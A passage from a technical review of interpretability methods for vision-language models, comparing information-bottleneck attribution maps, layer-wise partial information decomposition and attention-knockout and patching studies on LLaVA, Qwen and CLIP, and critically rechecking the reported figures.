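| X-ray texts | 2.28 | 1.16 | 35.48 | 57.20 | 16.31 | 15.79 |

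M2IB does best on images. On texts, it scores worse in several comparisons than methods that try many masks, an approach that works well for short inputs. One of these methods, RISE, needs about 2,300 runs and 7.8 seconds per pair, compared with 100 runs and 1.2 seconds for M2IB.

The first two tests favour M2IB, because they measure the same similarity that M2IB fits its λs to keep high. They also feed CLIP unfamiliar inputs. The retraining test is more independent, although Wang and colleagues chose β, σ and the layer by their retraining scores on a separate set of pairs. In that search, with the best layer and noise level for web images, the score was 12.72 with β at 0.1, 7.75 with β at 1 and 8.88 with β at 0.01. A poor choice of β could remove most of M2IB's lead.

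On the X-rays, the highlighted areas overlapped the boxes that mark the findings by 22.59 per cent on average, where 100 per cent would be a perfect fit. The best other method reached 21.65 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may locate findings only roughly, and that boxes fit irregular regions poorly. The resolution probably matters too, since this version of CLIP divides an image into only a 7 by 7 grid of patches.

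They also replaced CLIP's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the maps changed, which is a basic requirement for maps meant to explain a model. An edge detector can draw a plausible map of a photograph without using the model, so its map would stay the same.

### A bottleneck without noise

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that M2IB depends on β and that its random noise can produce a different map each time. They add that a divergence is never negative, so the map can't mark evidence against a match. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face although the text is about a dog.

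Their method, NIB, multiplies all of the layer's features by a single number λ and raises it from 0 to 1. The score of a position is the sum over its features r of

∫ r × (∂S/∂z) dλ, with z = λr

where S is the similarity with the caption. The scores of all positions add up to the difference in similarity between the full features and all zeros, and some of them can be negative. This is the same calculation as integrated gradients, an older attribution method, applied to a hidden layer. It divides interactions equally, much as Shapley values do. If S were the product of two features that both equal 1, each would get 0.5.

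NIB has no random noise and no β, but it no longer measures information. Zhu and colleagues start from a version with noise of variance σ² and let the variance shrink to zero. In the noisy version, the bound for one feature is λ²r²/(2σ²) nats. For r = 2 and λ = 1, the bound is 2 nats when σ² is 1 and 200 nats when σ² is 0.01, and it grows without limit as σ² approaches zero. Without noise, dividing by a known λ recovers the features exactly, so no information is lost unless λ is zero. The scores are shares of a similarity and cannot be read as bits.

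Zhu and colleagues report that NIB improves image interpretability by an average of 9 per cent, text interpretability by 58.83 per cent and speed by 63.95 per cent. These figures match their results only when NIB is compared with M2IB. The first two are averages of the relative gains in the drop and increase tests over three data sets. The speed figure is the time saved per pair, so NIB processes 2.4 to 3.1 times as many pairs per second as M2IB. A method by Chefer and colleagues was faster than NIB on two of the three data sets.

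The M2IB scores behind these gains correspond to a β of about 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also tried other values, and the table shows the drop test results for two of them.

| Data | Map of | M2IB, β = 0.1 | M2IB, β = 0.01 | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Image | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| | Text | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet | Image | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | Text | 2.54 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
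| Flickr8k | Image | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| | Text | 2.08 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

With β at 0.01, M2IB has a smaller drop for images than NIB on all three data sets. Calculated as before, NIB's average result would then be a gain of about 40 per cent for text and a loss of about 3 per cent for images. NIB still does better on text in these tests, but how much better depends on how well M2IB is tuned. Wang and colleagues had reported a drop of 1.06 for M2IB on web captions, well below the 1.71 in the newer study.

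NIB's results also depend on its settings, including the layer and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. On ImageNet texts, the drop is 0.42 at layer 9 but 2.42 at layer 6. On Flickr8k texts, it rises from 0.38 with 5 steps to 0.83 with 20. More steps should bring the scores closer to the integral that defines them, so part of the good result on text comes from a coarse approximation.

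### Captions that don't match

Both methods assume that the caption describes the image. If it doesn't, M2IB still maps whatever raises their similarity. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call this a forced explanation. Their version adds a small network that estimates each pair's reliability and reduces the pressure to match the caption when reliability is low. In their example of a mismatched pair, the map is almost empty.

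They attribute the problem to an objective that treats good and bad pairs in a data set alike. This can't be the whole explanation for M2IB, which fits each pair separately, so a bad pair has no effect on the map of a good one. A low similarity score would already show a user that there is little to explain, and reporting it next to the map takes no extra work.

### Access, and models that write answers

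M2IB and NIB must change the output of one hidden layer during a run and compute gradients through the layers after it, so in practice they work only on models with downloadable weights, whereas RISE needs only the similarity score.

The published tests of M2IB and NIB use CLIP, but the same bottleneck could be added to a model that generates answers. The log-probability of the answer would replace the cosine similarity in the objective, much like what Schulz and colleagues did with classifiers. If the question stays intact, the bottleneck can discard any image information that the text also supplies. The map would then combine the information unique to the image with the synergy between image and text. Removing the whole image also measures these two together.

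*VIB-Probe* (2026) trains a bottleneck on the outputs of attention heads in LLaVA-style generative models to detect hallucinations. The bottleneck helps find internal signals that accompany unsupported statements, which is a different task from measuring how much of the image an answer needs.

With a long answer, one must also choose which words to explain. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) keeps only the tokens whose probability rises most when the real image replaces an uninformative one.

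A map of the image positions may be incomplete even for a well-chosen token, because image content also reaches the answer through the reasoning the model has already written. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore estimates how much each earlier token contributes to each later one and follows these contributions back to the image.

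## Decomposing the information layer by layer

The bottlenecks in the previous section locate information within an image. Three groups have repeated the decomposition at every layer to find the depth at which a model combines the image with the text. All three tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and got conflicting results for it. One found that synergy jumps at the output, another that language-unique information dominates near the output, and the third that the unique parts barely change with depth. Much of the conflict arises because the groups use different variables for the image, the text and the answer.

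### Reading each layer as if it were the last

Xiu and colleagues use the logit lens. If h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and W is the final output map, the provisional prediction at that layer is

p_ℓ(y|v,l) = softmax(W h_ℓ)

They pass each layer's predictions to BATCH. V and L remain the averaged input embeddings, so only Y changes from layer to layer.

Xiu and colleagues tried this on two sizes each of InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, using MMBench and PMC-VQA. The lens failed on InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which leaves four models in the main comparison. In those four, synergy appears in the middle-to-late layers, often declines a little, and jumps at the last layer. R and U_V stay small throughout. U_L builds up until the second-to-last layer and then drops sharply, except in InternVL3-2B, where it doesn't drop. Xiu and colleagues suggest that InternVL3-2B's smaller, shallower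 language model may lack the capacity for the final step, which they interpret as a decisive fusion of image and text.

The lens can miss information that a layer already holds, because the output map was trained to read only the last layer's states. Qwen2.5-VL-7B must process the question somewhere in its middle layers, even though the lens produces nothing meaningful there. When synergy rises late, the model may therefore have combined its inputs in earlier layers, with the result becoming readable through the lens only later.

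The final jump could also reflect a change in confidence. When the image alone predicts almost nothing, as on most of these tests, U_L is H(Y) minus the model's uncertainty without the image, and S is how much the image reduces that uncertainty. Suppose H(Y) is 2 bits, and at the second-to-last layer the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits without the image and 0.3 bits with it. Then U_L is 1.5 bits and S is 0.2 bits. If the last layer raises the uncertainty without the image to 1.3 bits and changes nothing else, U_L drops to 0.7 bits and S jumps to 1 bit, even though the model could favour the same options at both layers.

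The rule that replaces low-probability predictions with even splits may add to the effect by setting all four parts to zero in the early layers and by raising S at the last layer if the model declines to answer without the image.

### PID Flow

Wu, Zhang and Zhou, in *How Vision Becomes Language*, decompose the states inside the model instead of its provisional answers. They compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with LLaVA-1.6-7B, which processes images at higher resolution, on six types of question from GQA. For each type, they kept at least 900 questions that the models answered correctly. Their method, PID Flow, has five steps at each layer:

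1. Average the states at the image positions into one vector, V_ℓ, and those at the question positions into another, L_ℓ.
2. Reduce both vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The retained components cover 95 per cent of the variance.
3. Train a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that reshapes the data towards a Gaussian distribution.
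4. Calculate the mutual informations from the correlations in the reshaped data.
5. Set R to the smaller of I(V_ℓ;Y) and I(L_ℓ;Y), and obtain the other parts from the identities.

The Gaussian shape makes the fourth step easy. For two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ,

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits and a correlation of 0.9 to 1.2 bits.

Wu and colleagues call the rule in the fifth step I_min. Their version compares averages over all answers, unlike Williams and Beer's, but both versions misclassify two separate bits in the same way.

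U_V is highest in the first two layers and then declines. U_L reaches a low point around layer 13 and rises steeply from about layer 19. Wu and colleagues call this "modal transduction", meaning that the model translates image content into its language representation and computes its answer there. The table gives their values, in bits, for LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 31. The last column is calculated from the others.

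| Question type | R | U_V | U_L | S | Total | S as share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 2.01 | 14.18 | 1.71 | 19.03 | 9.0 |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 5.31 | 15.40 | 3.54 | 31.99 | 11.1 |
| Choose a relation | 0.13 | 0.50 | 18.83 | 0.65 | 20.11 | 3.2 |
| Compare attributes | 0.22 | 0.01 | 24.54 | 0.83 | 25.60 | 3.2 |
| Logical choice | 0.07 | 0.58 | 12.62 | 0.35 | 13.62 | 2.6 |
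| Query an attribute | 0.03 | 0.00 | 22.70 | 0.59 | 23.32 | 2.5 |

Wu and colleagues put the average share of U_L at about 82 per cent. The curves for the two LLaVA models have an average correlation of 0.96 across layers, so the pattern is reproducible. But the models share an image encoder and have closely related language models, and any error in the estimator would affect both.

### Checking the numbers

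Several of these results conflict with other parts of the same study. Recalculating the study's table and comparing it with the formulas reveals these conflicts, which Wu and colleagues don't discuss.

According to the abstract, synergy makes up less than 2 per cent of the total. In the table it is still small, but it exceeds 2 per cent for every question type, ranging from 2.5 to 11.1 per cent with an average of about 5.

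The unique parts don't follow from the stated rule either. If R is the smaller of I(V_ℓ;Y) and I(L_ℓ;Y), subtracting it from both must leave one unique part at zero, but both unique parts are positive in five of the six rows. This could happen if Wu and colleagues applied the rule to separate components and added up the results, but their formulas don't include such a step.

The most serious problem is the size of the totals. The smallest is 13.62 bits, which would require a discrete answer to have more than 12,500 possible values. But 900 questions can have at most 900 different answers, or 9.8 bits. The main text calls Y discrete and later describes it as the task label. The appendix instead defines Y as the logit of the correct answer token, its raw score before the softmax. A logit is continuous, so the limit set by the number of possible answers doesn't apply.

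Even for a logit, the totals are implausibly high. If Y is a single Gaussian number, the formula above also gives the total, with ρ² as the share of the variation in Y that V_ℓ and L_ℓ together explain. A total of 13.62 bits would leave one part in 158 million of that variation unexplained. A total of 31.99 bits would leave one part in 18 billion billion, so little that double-precision arithmetic would round ρ² to 1. Averaged and compressed states are unlikely to predict a logit so precisely.

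The sample is also too small to confirm such values without strong assumptions. McAllester (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distribution, any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the maximum for such a bound as log N, which is 9.8 bits for 900 examples. PID Flow can produce values above this maximum because it assumes a Gaussian distribution, but those values depend on that assumption.

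A related method gives some idea of the accuracy to expect. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) also uses flows, but with the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues. It tests the method on artificial data with a known exact decomposition. In the largest test, the true total was 7.29 bits and the estimate was 4.95. The totals in the LLaVA study are about two to four times the largest value in that test.

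Zhao and colleagues train a separate flow for each variable, which keeps the mutual information unchanged. The appendix of the LLaVA study instead describes one flow for the question states and Y jointly, and another for the image states and Y jointly. Transforming two variables jointly can create mutual information between them. For example, if X and Y are independent standard Gaussian variables, the invertible map from (X, Y) to (X, X + Y) raises the mutual information from zero to 0.5 bits. Using two flows also produces two versions of Y, but the total requires a single version.

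Defining Y as the logit of the correct answer also means that the study measures how strongly the model supports that answer, not which answer it gives. Suppose a model is shown pictures of traffic lights and correctly answers "red" or "green", each time with a logit of 15. The picture fully determines the model's answer, but the logit never changes, so I(V;Y) is zero.

Wu and colleagues call the parts of their decomposition "operational proxies" and advise caution about the absolute values. The rise and fall of the curves across layers may be more reliable than the values in bits, but each part's share depends on the same calculations as the totals.

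### Iterative scaling without training

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, avoid training any networks. They use the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues and solve the same problem as CVX with a faster algorithm, iterative proportional fitting. The measurement works as follows:

1. Sort the image, text and output embeddings into clusters, and replace each embedding with its cluster number. The output cluster serves as Y.
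2. Count how often the clusters occur together to obtain the image-answer table p(v,y) and the text-answer table p(l,y).
3. Start with Q(v,l,y) = p(v,y) p(l,y) / p(y), which makes image and text independent once the answer is known.
4. Add up Q over the K answers and spread the result evenly among them: Q̃(v,l,y) = Q(v,l)/K.
5. For each answer, use Sinkhorn's algorithm to make Q̃ match the two tables again. The result is the new Q.
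6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the changes become negligible, for at most 50 rounds, and calculate the four parts from the final Q.

In the ticket-and-gate example, the best Q assigns zero probability to the gate being open when the traveller has no ticket, while the true probability is 0.25. The algorithm starts with a probability of 0.167, reaches 0.114 after one round and 0.079 after two, and continues towards zero. For exclusive-or, the starting Q is already the solution.

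The algorithm can greatly reduce computation. With 20 clusters for each variable, Q has 8,000 entries. In the worst case, the work for one step of a CVX solver grows with the cube of that number, which is 512 billion. One round of iterative scaling with 100 rescalings needs on the order of 800,000 operations. But the algorithm only reduces the computation needed to find Q, not the loss from clustering, and Amit and colleagues don't state how many clusters they used.

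They also tested the estimator on simple logical rules and report that its estimates matched the expected values. However, when explaining AND, they say that each input has some unique information, but neither has any under the definition they use.

On the ScienceQA benchmark, redundancy in LLaVA-1.5-7B was highest at the first layer and fell quickly. Text-unique and image-unique information stayed fairly stable across all 33 layers, with text-unique information slightly higher, while synergy fluctuated. The much smaller SmolVLM-500M had 0.57 to 0.85 bits of text-unique information, 0.48 to 0.70 bits of image-unique information and 0.25 to 0.48 bits of synergy. Neither model had the late surge in text-unique information (U_L) that Wu and colleagues report.

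To compare whole models, Amit and colleagues use the text's share of the unique information:

C_L = U_L / (U_V + U_L)

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share was between 52.4 and 59.2 per cent on five benchmarks. On GQA it was 57.9 per cent, whereas applying the same formula to the averages from PID Flow gives 93 per cent. The two studies used different samples of questions, and Amit and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

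The score leaves out redundancy and synergy, so it can't describe a model that relies mainly on combining its inputs. With exclusive-or, both unique parts are zero and the score is undefined. A model with 0.01 bits in each unique part and 1 bit of synergy would score 50 per cent, the same as a model with 1 bit in each unique part and no synergy.

A test with altered inputs also raises doubts. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's share from 57.4 to 52.3 per cent, although Amit and colleagues write that it increased the reliance on text. Adding noise to the image raised the image's share from 42.6 to 44.9 per cent. If every question received the same filler, the input text would carry no information, so the 52.3 per cent would have to come from image content that had reached the text positions or from errors in the estimate.

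Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) cover six models and six benchmarks in their version, published under the same title. They attribute a persistent imbalance between image and text to low synergy.

### Why the results for LLaVA-1.5 differ

The three studies give the letters V, L and Y different meanings.

| | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and L | Averaged input embeddings | Averaged states at the same layer | Clustered internal embeddings |
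| Y | Provisional option letter | Logit of the correct answer | Cluster of output embeddings |
| Redundancy | Bertschinger's definition | Smaller of the two informations | Bertschinger's definition |
| Estimator | BATCH | Flow and Gaussian formula | Iterative scaling |
| Questions in the layer analysis | MMBench, PMC-VQA | GQA | ScienceQA |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | S jumps at the output, U_L drops | U_L dominates near the output | Unique parts stable, S fluctuates |

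The first two studies probably disagree mainly because they choose V and L differently. In the map question with two states and shuffled options, the full bit of information is synergy if the input embeddings are the sources.

Now suppose that attention has carried the identity of the state from the image positions to the question positions by layer 20. The hidden states at the question positions now contain both the state's identity and the list, so they determine the letter on their own. Those at the image positions still don't, because they lack the list. With the hidden states of layer 20 as sources, the same bit is language-unique and synergy is zero, even though the model has combined image and text and its answers haven't changed.

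In the late layers, U_L thus measures the information held at the text positions, wherever it came from. U_L tends to grow towards the output in any model of this kind, because the model produces its answer from a position at the end of the text. Even a model that relied entirely on the image could end with a high U_L. The result doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that these models translate images into language instead of fusing the two, because fusing them can also produce a high U_L.

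Translation alone also can't explain why redundancy (R) is so low. If the model copies an object's colour from the image positions to the question positions, both hold it, and the information becomes redundant. Yet R is below 0.3 bits for four of the six question types. Either the image positions lose the relevant content, or averaging hides it, since a small object may occupy only a few of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image positions.

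Flow-based methods don't always produce low synergy. Zhao and colleagues also used flows and Gaussian formulas, but their sources were features of the original image and question, and they found high synergy (0.76) on VQA 2.0. This result describes the questions rather than LLaVA, because their target was the correct answer.

The redundancy rule probably matters less here than the choice of target. When all three variables are single Gaussian numbers, Zhao and colleagues themselves use the smaller of the two information values as the exact redundancy. The choice of target could make a larger difference because a provisional letter and the strength of support for the correct answer can vary independently.

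The studies may be comparing different layers. Wu and colleagues number the embeddings as layer 0 and the output of the last block as layer 32, so the layer 31 they call "final" would be the second to last. Xiu and colleagues also find the highest U_L in the second-to-last layer, just before it drops. But Wu and colleagues also refer to 32 layers in total, so they may have numbered the blocks from zero in their results, which would make layer 31 the last.

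### Blocking the path from image to question

The curves alone can't establish that image content moves into the question positions. To test this, Wu and colleagues used attention knockout, which they adapted from research on text-only models.

At each position in a layer, attention scores every position it can draw on, and the softmax turns these scores into weights. If one image position and two text positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A knockout replaces the image position's score with minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

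Wu and colleagues blocked the path from all image positions to all question positions in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that U_V would rise because image content would stay at the image positions, that S would rise because the model would have to combine image and text information later, and that the total would rise because this indirect route is less efficient. The table shows the percentage changes at layer 31.

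| Question type | U_V | S | Total | U_L | Predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | +18.1 | +25.9 | +8.6 | +7.7 | 3 |
| Logical choice | +7.7 | +9.8 | +4.1 | +3.8 | 3 |
| Query an attribute | 0 | +25.2 | +10.0 | +9.5 | 2 |
| Choose an attribute | +6.0 | −5.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 | 1 |
| Choose a category | +4.5 | −3.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 | 1 |
| Compare attributes | −86.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |

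All three predictions held for only two of the six question types. Of the 18 individual predictions, 10 held, while guessing the direction of each change would get about nine right on average. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to question type, suggesting, for example, that redundancy gives the model other ways to reach an answer when it chooses a category. They expected such questions to be less sensitive, but lower sensitivity would mean a smaller effect rather than one in the opposite direction.

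Some of the changes are also within the range of error. For the same unaltered model, the synergy for choosing a category is 3.30 bits in one of the study's tables and 3.50 in another. This 6 per cent difference is larger than the 3.9 per cent change that the knockout produced. U_V for comparing attributes fell by 86.3 per cent, but only from 0.08 to 0.01 bits.

The predictions leave out the most direct test, which is how the knockout affects U_L. If U_L consists largely of translated image content, cutting the question positions off from the image should reduce it sharply, but it changed by between −3.3 and +9.5 per cent. Most of this information may have come from the text all along. Alternatively, the knockout may have changed Y as well, since a model that can no longer use the image normally may base its support for an answer on the question alone. Either way, U_L is high whether or not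 the question positions can receive the image, so a high value isn't evidence that they contain translated image content.

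## What these measurements can and cannot show about internal reasoning

Wu and colleagues blocked attention in LLaVA because their information curves alone couldn't show how image content moves through the model. Measures that use only a model's answers are more limited. They give two models the same score whenever the models' answer probabilities match with both inputs, without the image, and without the text, no matter how differently the models work inside.

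### Two systems with the same answers

Two systems could handle the earlier map question differently. In that question, the map shows Massachusetts or Vermont, and either state may come first in the list of options. One system merges the image and text in its first few layers, where the token positions of the listed names take in information from the image and the system gives more weight to the name that matches the map. The other system has two separate parts. A captioner receives only the map and writes "This is Vermont", and a text-only model then searches the list for that name.

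Suppose both systems give the correct letter a probability of 0.9. When noise replaces the map, the merging system has nothing to match, the captioner writes "a coloured pattern", and both systems give each letter 0.5. They do the same when noise replaces the list. Each letter is correct half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain with both inputs present. For both systems,

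I(V;Y) = 0, I(L;Y) = 0, I(V,L;Y) = 0.531

The decomposition gives 0.531 bits of synergy and zero for the other three parts. No part of the captioning system receives both the map and the list, although Xiu and colleagues would interpret these values as fusion of image and text.

Any measure of this kind depends on how often each image and text occur together, and on the model's predictions from both inputs, the image alone and the text alone. The model's internal mechanism affects the score only through those predictions. Adding more questions of the same kind, using a better estimator or redefining redundancy therefore can't distinguish the two systems. BATCH also uses the averaged input embeddings, but the model forms these before any reasoning starts, and both systems could have the same ones.

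The argument applies only to inputs on which the systems agree. If the question were what colour the map is, the text-only model would have to guess from the captioner's sentence, while the merging system could still answer. New questions can therefore distinguish systems that one benchmark can't. But if the captioner wrote fuller descriptions, the text-only model could answer this question too. A model's written reasoning doesn't establish how it reached its answer either, since models confidently describe images they never received.

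### Claims that don't depend on the mechanism

If a researcher swaps the picture, keeps the text the same and gets a different answer, the picture influences the answer. This tests the whole model, so the result holds whether the model merges the picture with the text or captions the picture first.

These measurements can also show that two models behave differently, whatever the cause, provided that the questions and the replacement images are the same. For example, when Fang and colleagues removed the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost far more accuracy on MMBench than Gemma3-4B did.

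Output-level tests can also show that a model didn't need the image for an answer, if it gives the same answer with the same confidence after the image is removed. The model may still have used the image when it was available, and relied on the text alone only once the image was gone.

Words like "fusion", "translation" and "override" describe processes inside the model. To support such descriptions, researchers have to look at the model's internal states and distinguish three properties of the information there. Information is present in a state if an observer can read it, for example with the logit lens or with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the states. The model uses the information if later steps in an ordinary run draw on it. The information causes the answer if changing it would change the answer.

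A model may contain information that no later layer uses. Even information the model does use may not decide the answer. Suppose a model checks two places for a red light and answers "stop" if it finds one in either. If both lights are red, changing just one to green leaves the answer at "stop", even though the model uses both places.

### Information flow as the effect of an intervention

Mutual information between a state and the answer can't distinguish these cases, because it records only what occurs together. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed a measure that depends on interventions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2008. Its setting is a network of variables in which arrows mark direct causes. To intervene on a variable, one sets its value by hand and cuts the arrows that lead into it. If p(b|â) is the probability of b after setting A to a, the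 flow from A to B is

flow(A→B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b|â) log₂ [ p(b|â) / Σ p(a′) p(b|â′) ]

This is the formula for mutual information with one change: setting a takes the place of observing it.

Two positions in a model can share information through a common cause even when neither affects the other. Suppose a photograph shows a light that is equally likely to be red or green, and the model copies the colour to one image position and one question position. Each copy can be predicted from the other, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information. But if the light is red and a researcher changes the copy at the image position to "green", the copy at the question position stays "red", so the flow between them is zero. A probe on either copy could predict the model's answer perfectly even if the model computed the answer from the other one.

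One part of a system can also influence another when the mutual information between them is zero. In Ay and Polani's version of this network, another variable is the exclusive-or of the two copies. The copies always agree, so this variable is always 0 and has no mutual information with anything. But if one copy is held fixed, the variable depends on the original colour, and the flow from the colour to the variable is 1 bit.

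Another of their examples applies directly to image and text. The picture and the text always show the same colour, and the answer is that colour. One model copies the colour from the picture. A second model gives the shared colour when the inputs agree and guesses when they conflict. Because the inputs never conflict in ordinary use, both models give the same answers, with 1 bit of redundancy and an I(Y;V|L) of zero.

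If the text stays at "red" while the picture varies, the model that copies the picture always answers with the picture's color, so the flow from picture to answer is 1 bit. The guessing model answers "red" when the picture is red, and "red" or "green" with equal probability when it is green. It answers "green" a quarter of the time overall, so the flow is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The flow would be zero for a third model that copies the text.

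Setting the text by hand doesn't affect which image is drawn, so this calculation pairs each text with every image. It is the swapping test from the second section, with a divergence in place of accuracy. Unlike I(Y;V|L), it can be nonzero on a benchmark with one image per question. However, it includes mismatched pairs that may never occur in use.

Masking also intervenes on the input, so Xiu and colleagues' pipeline could distinguish the model that copies the picture from the one that copies the text, although a strict decomposition of the two models' ordinary answers could not.

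Ay and Polani define information flow for variables with a finite number of values. A model's hidden states are long vectors of continuous numbers, so studies that intervene on them usually report changes in accuracy or in the probability of an answer instead of information flow in bits.

### Blocking the paths from image to answer

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR 2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention knockout to trace these paths in four LLaVA models. They took the same six types of GQA question that Wu and colleagues later used, with about 920 questions per type, and kept only those that the model under study answered correctly. They blocked one path at a time in a window of nine neighbouring layers, moved the window through the model, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer. A fall from 0.9 to 0.36, for example,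 is a change of −60 per cent.

In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the path from image positions to question positions in the first few layers lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a second drop, which averaged about 21 per cent for four of the six question types and was smaller for the other two. The early drop was mostly due to blocking image patches outside the objects named in the question, and the later drop was mostly due to blocking patches containing those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first passes general information about the image to the question positions and then adds the relevant details.

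The last position, where the answer appears, received information mainly from the question positions. Blocking that path in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30 per cent. Blocking the direct path from the image to the last position had almost no effect for most question types.

Most of the transfer that knockout detects in LLaVA-1.5 is over well before the last layer. This conflicts with the view that the model fuses image and text in that layer, which Xiu and colleagues inferred from the jump in synergy there. The comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different questions, but it supports the other explanation for the jump, a late change in confidence.

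Part of the jump could also come from a change in the answer's format. Using the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the answer first appeared in lower case in the middle layers, with a probability of about 20 to 70 per cent. In later layers, the probability of the lower-case version fell almost to zero while that of the capitalised version rose. Someone who tracked only the capitalised word would conclude that the answer appeared much later than it did.

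The strong effect of blocking the path from image to question also adds to the doubts about U_L. When Wu and colleagues blocked the same path in LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of these four models, U_L barely changed.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied how LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies objects and reached a different conclusion about the last step. They replaced the image vectors at and next to an object's location, about 33 of the 576, with an average image vector. The model then failed on 87 per cent of the open questions about objects that it had answered correctly before, and its descriptions left out 72 per cent of the objects they had previously mentioned. The failure rate on yes/no questions was 51 per cent, well below the "over 70%" in the abstract. From a separate knockout experiment, they concluded that, in the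 middle to late layers, the last position takes object information directly from the image positions.

So one knockout study found almost no direct path from the image to the answer, and another found that the model uses it.

### Blocking the video from parts of the prompt

In a third knockout study, *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos. One sentence in each pair is correct, and the other differs in a detail about space, time or cause. The prompt contains both sentences as options, and the model's choice is whichever sentence it gives the higher probability as a complete reply. The knockout stops one part of the prompt from attending to the video in all layers.

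| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Spatial | Causal | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the video (%) | 67 | 81 | 43 |
| Accuracy from the text alone (%) | 54 | 62 | 39 |
| Change when the instruction can't draw on the video (points) | +0.06 | −0.81 | −1.50 |
| Change when option A can't | −5.00 | −7.87 | −6.50 |
| Change when option B can't | −2.62 | −4.87 | −4.50 |
| Change when the instruction and both options can't | −11.75 | −15.50 | −5.13 |
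| Change when the reply can't | −0.37 | +0.25 | −0.69 |

On spatial pairs, the video raises accuracy by 13 points, and cutting off the instruction and both options from the video removes 11.75 of those points. On causal pairs, the video adds 19 points and the same cut removes 15.5. The video therefore affects accuracy mostly through the options. The instruction matters little, as expected, since it is always "Choose the correct description" and mentions nothing in the video. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the questions named the objects.

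Accuracy understates the effect on individual answers. Cutting off the instruction and both options changed 26.4 per cent of the spatial choices but lowered accuracy by only 11.75 points. About 19 per cent of the choices must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 7 per cent from wrong to right.

The result fits the high synergy that Xiu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL on some multiple-choice tests, since the model appears to compare the visual input with the options. The knockout also indicates where this comparison happens, which the decomposition of answers couldn't do. Testa and colleagues go further and conclude that the models rely on these enriched options instead of on the video directly. Their evidence is that blocking the direct path from the video to the reply changes almost nothing, but a model can work without a path that it normally uses.

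### Patching reveals the usual route

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* by combining knockout with activation patching. They mainly used Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the key experiments on larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The tasks were to name an object, say where one object is relative to another, and say where an object is in the picture. The images were photographs and drawings of coloured shapes.

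For patching, they paired two images that have different correct answers to the same question, and kept only pairs on which the model got both right. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both images and store the hidden states from the second.
2. Run it on the first image again, but replace the states at the text positions with those stored from the second.
3. Check whether the answer follows the first image or the second.

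They also patched the image positions and the last position, one layer at a time. To measure partial effects, they used a restoration score:

score = (probability of the second image's answer after patching − before patching) / (its probability on the second image − before patching)

If "square" has a probability of 0.02 on a picture of a circle and 0.92 on a picture of a square, and patching raises the 0.02 to 0.47, the score is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

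Salazar and colleagues also tested whether the text positions are sufficient without the image. They gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the text states from a run with the real image. The table combines the three experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B. The knockout columns show changes in accuracy in percentage points, and the other columns show percentages.

| Task | Answers that follow patched text states | Direct path blocked | Image-to-text path blocked | Accuracy with noise image and real text states |
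|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: name the object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Shapes: relative position | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100.0 |
| Shapes: position in picture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Photos: name the object | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9 |
| Photos: relative position | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9 |
| Photos: position in picture | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8 |

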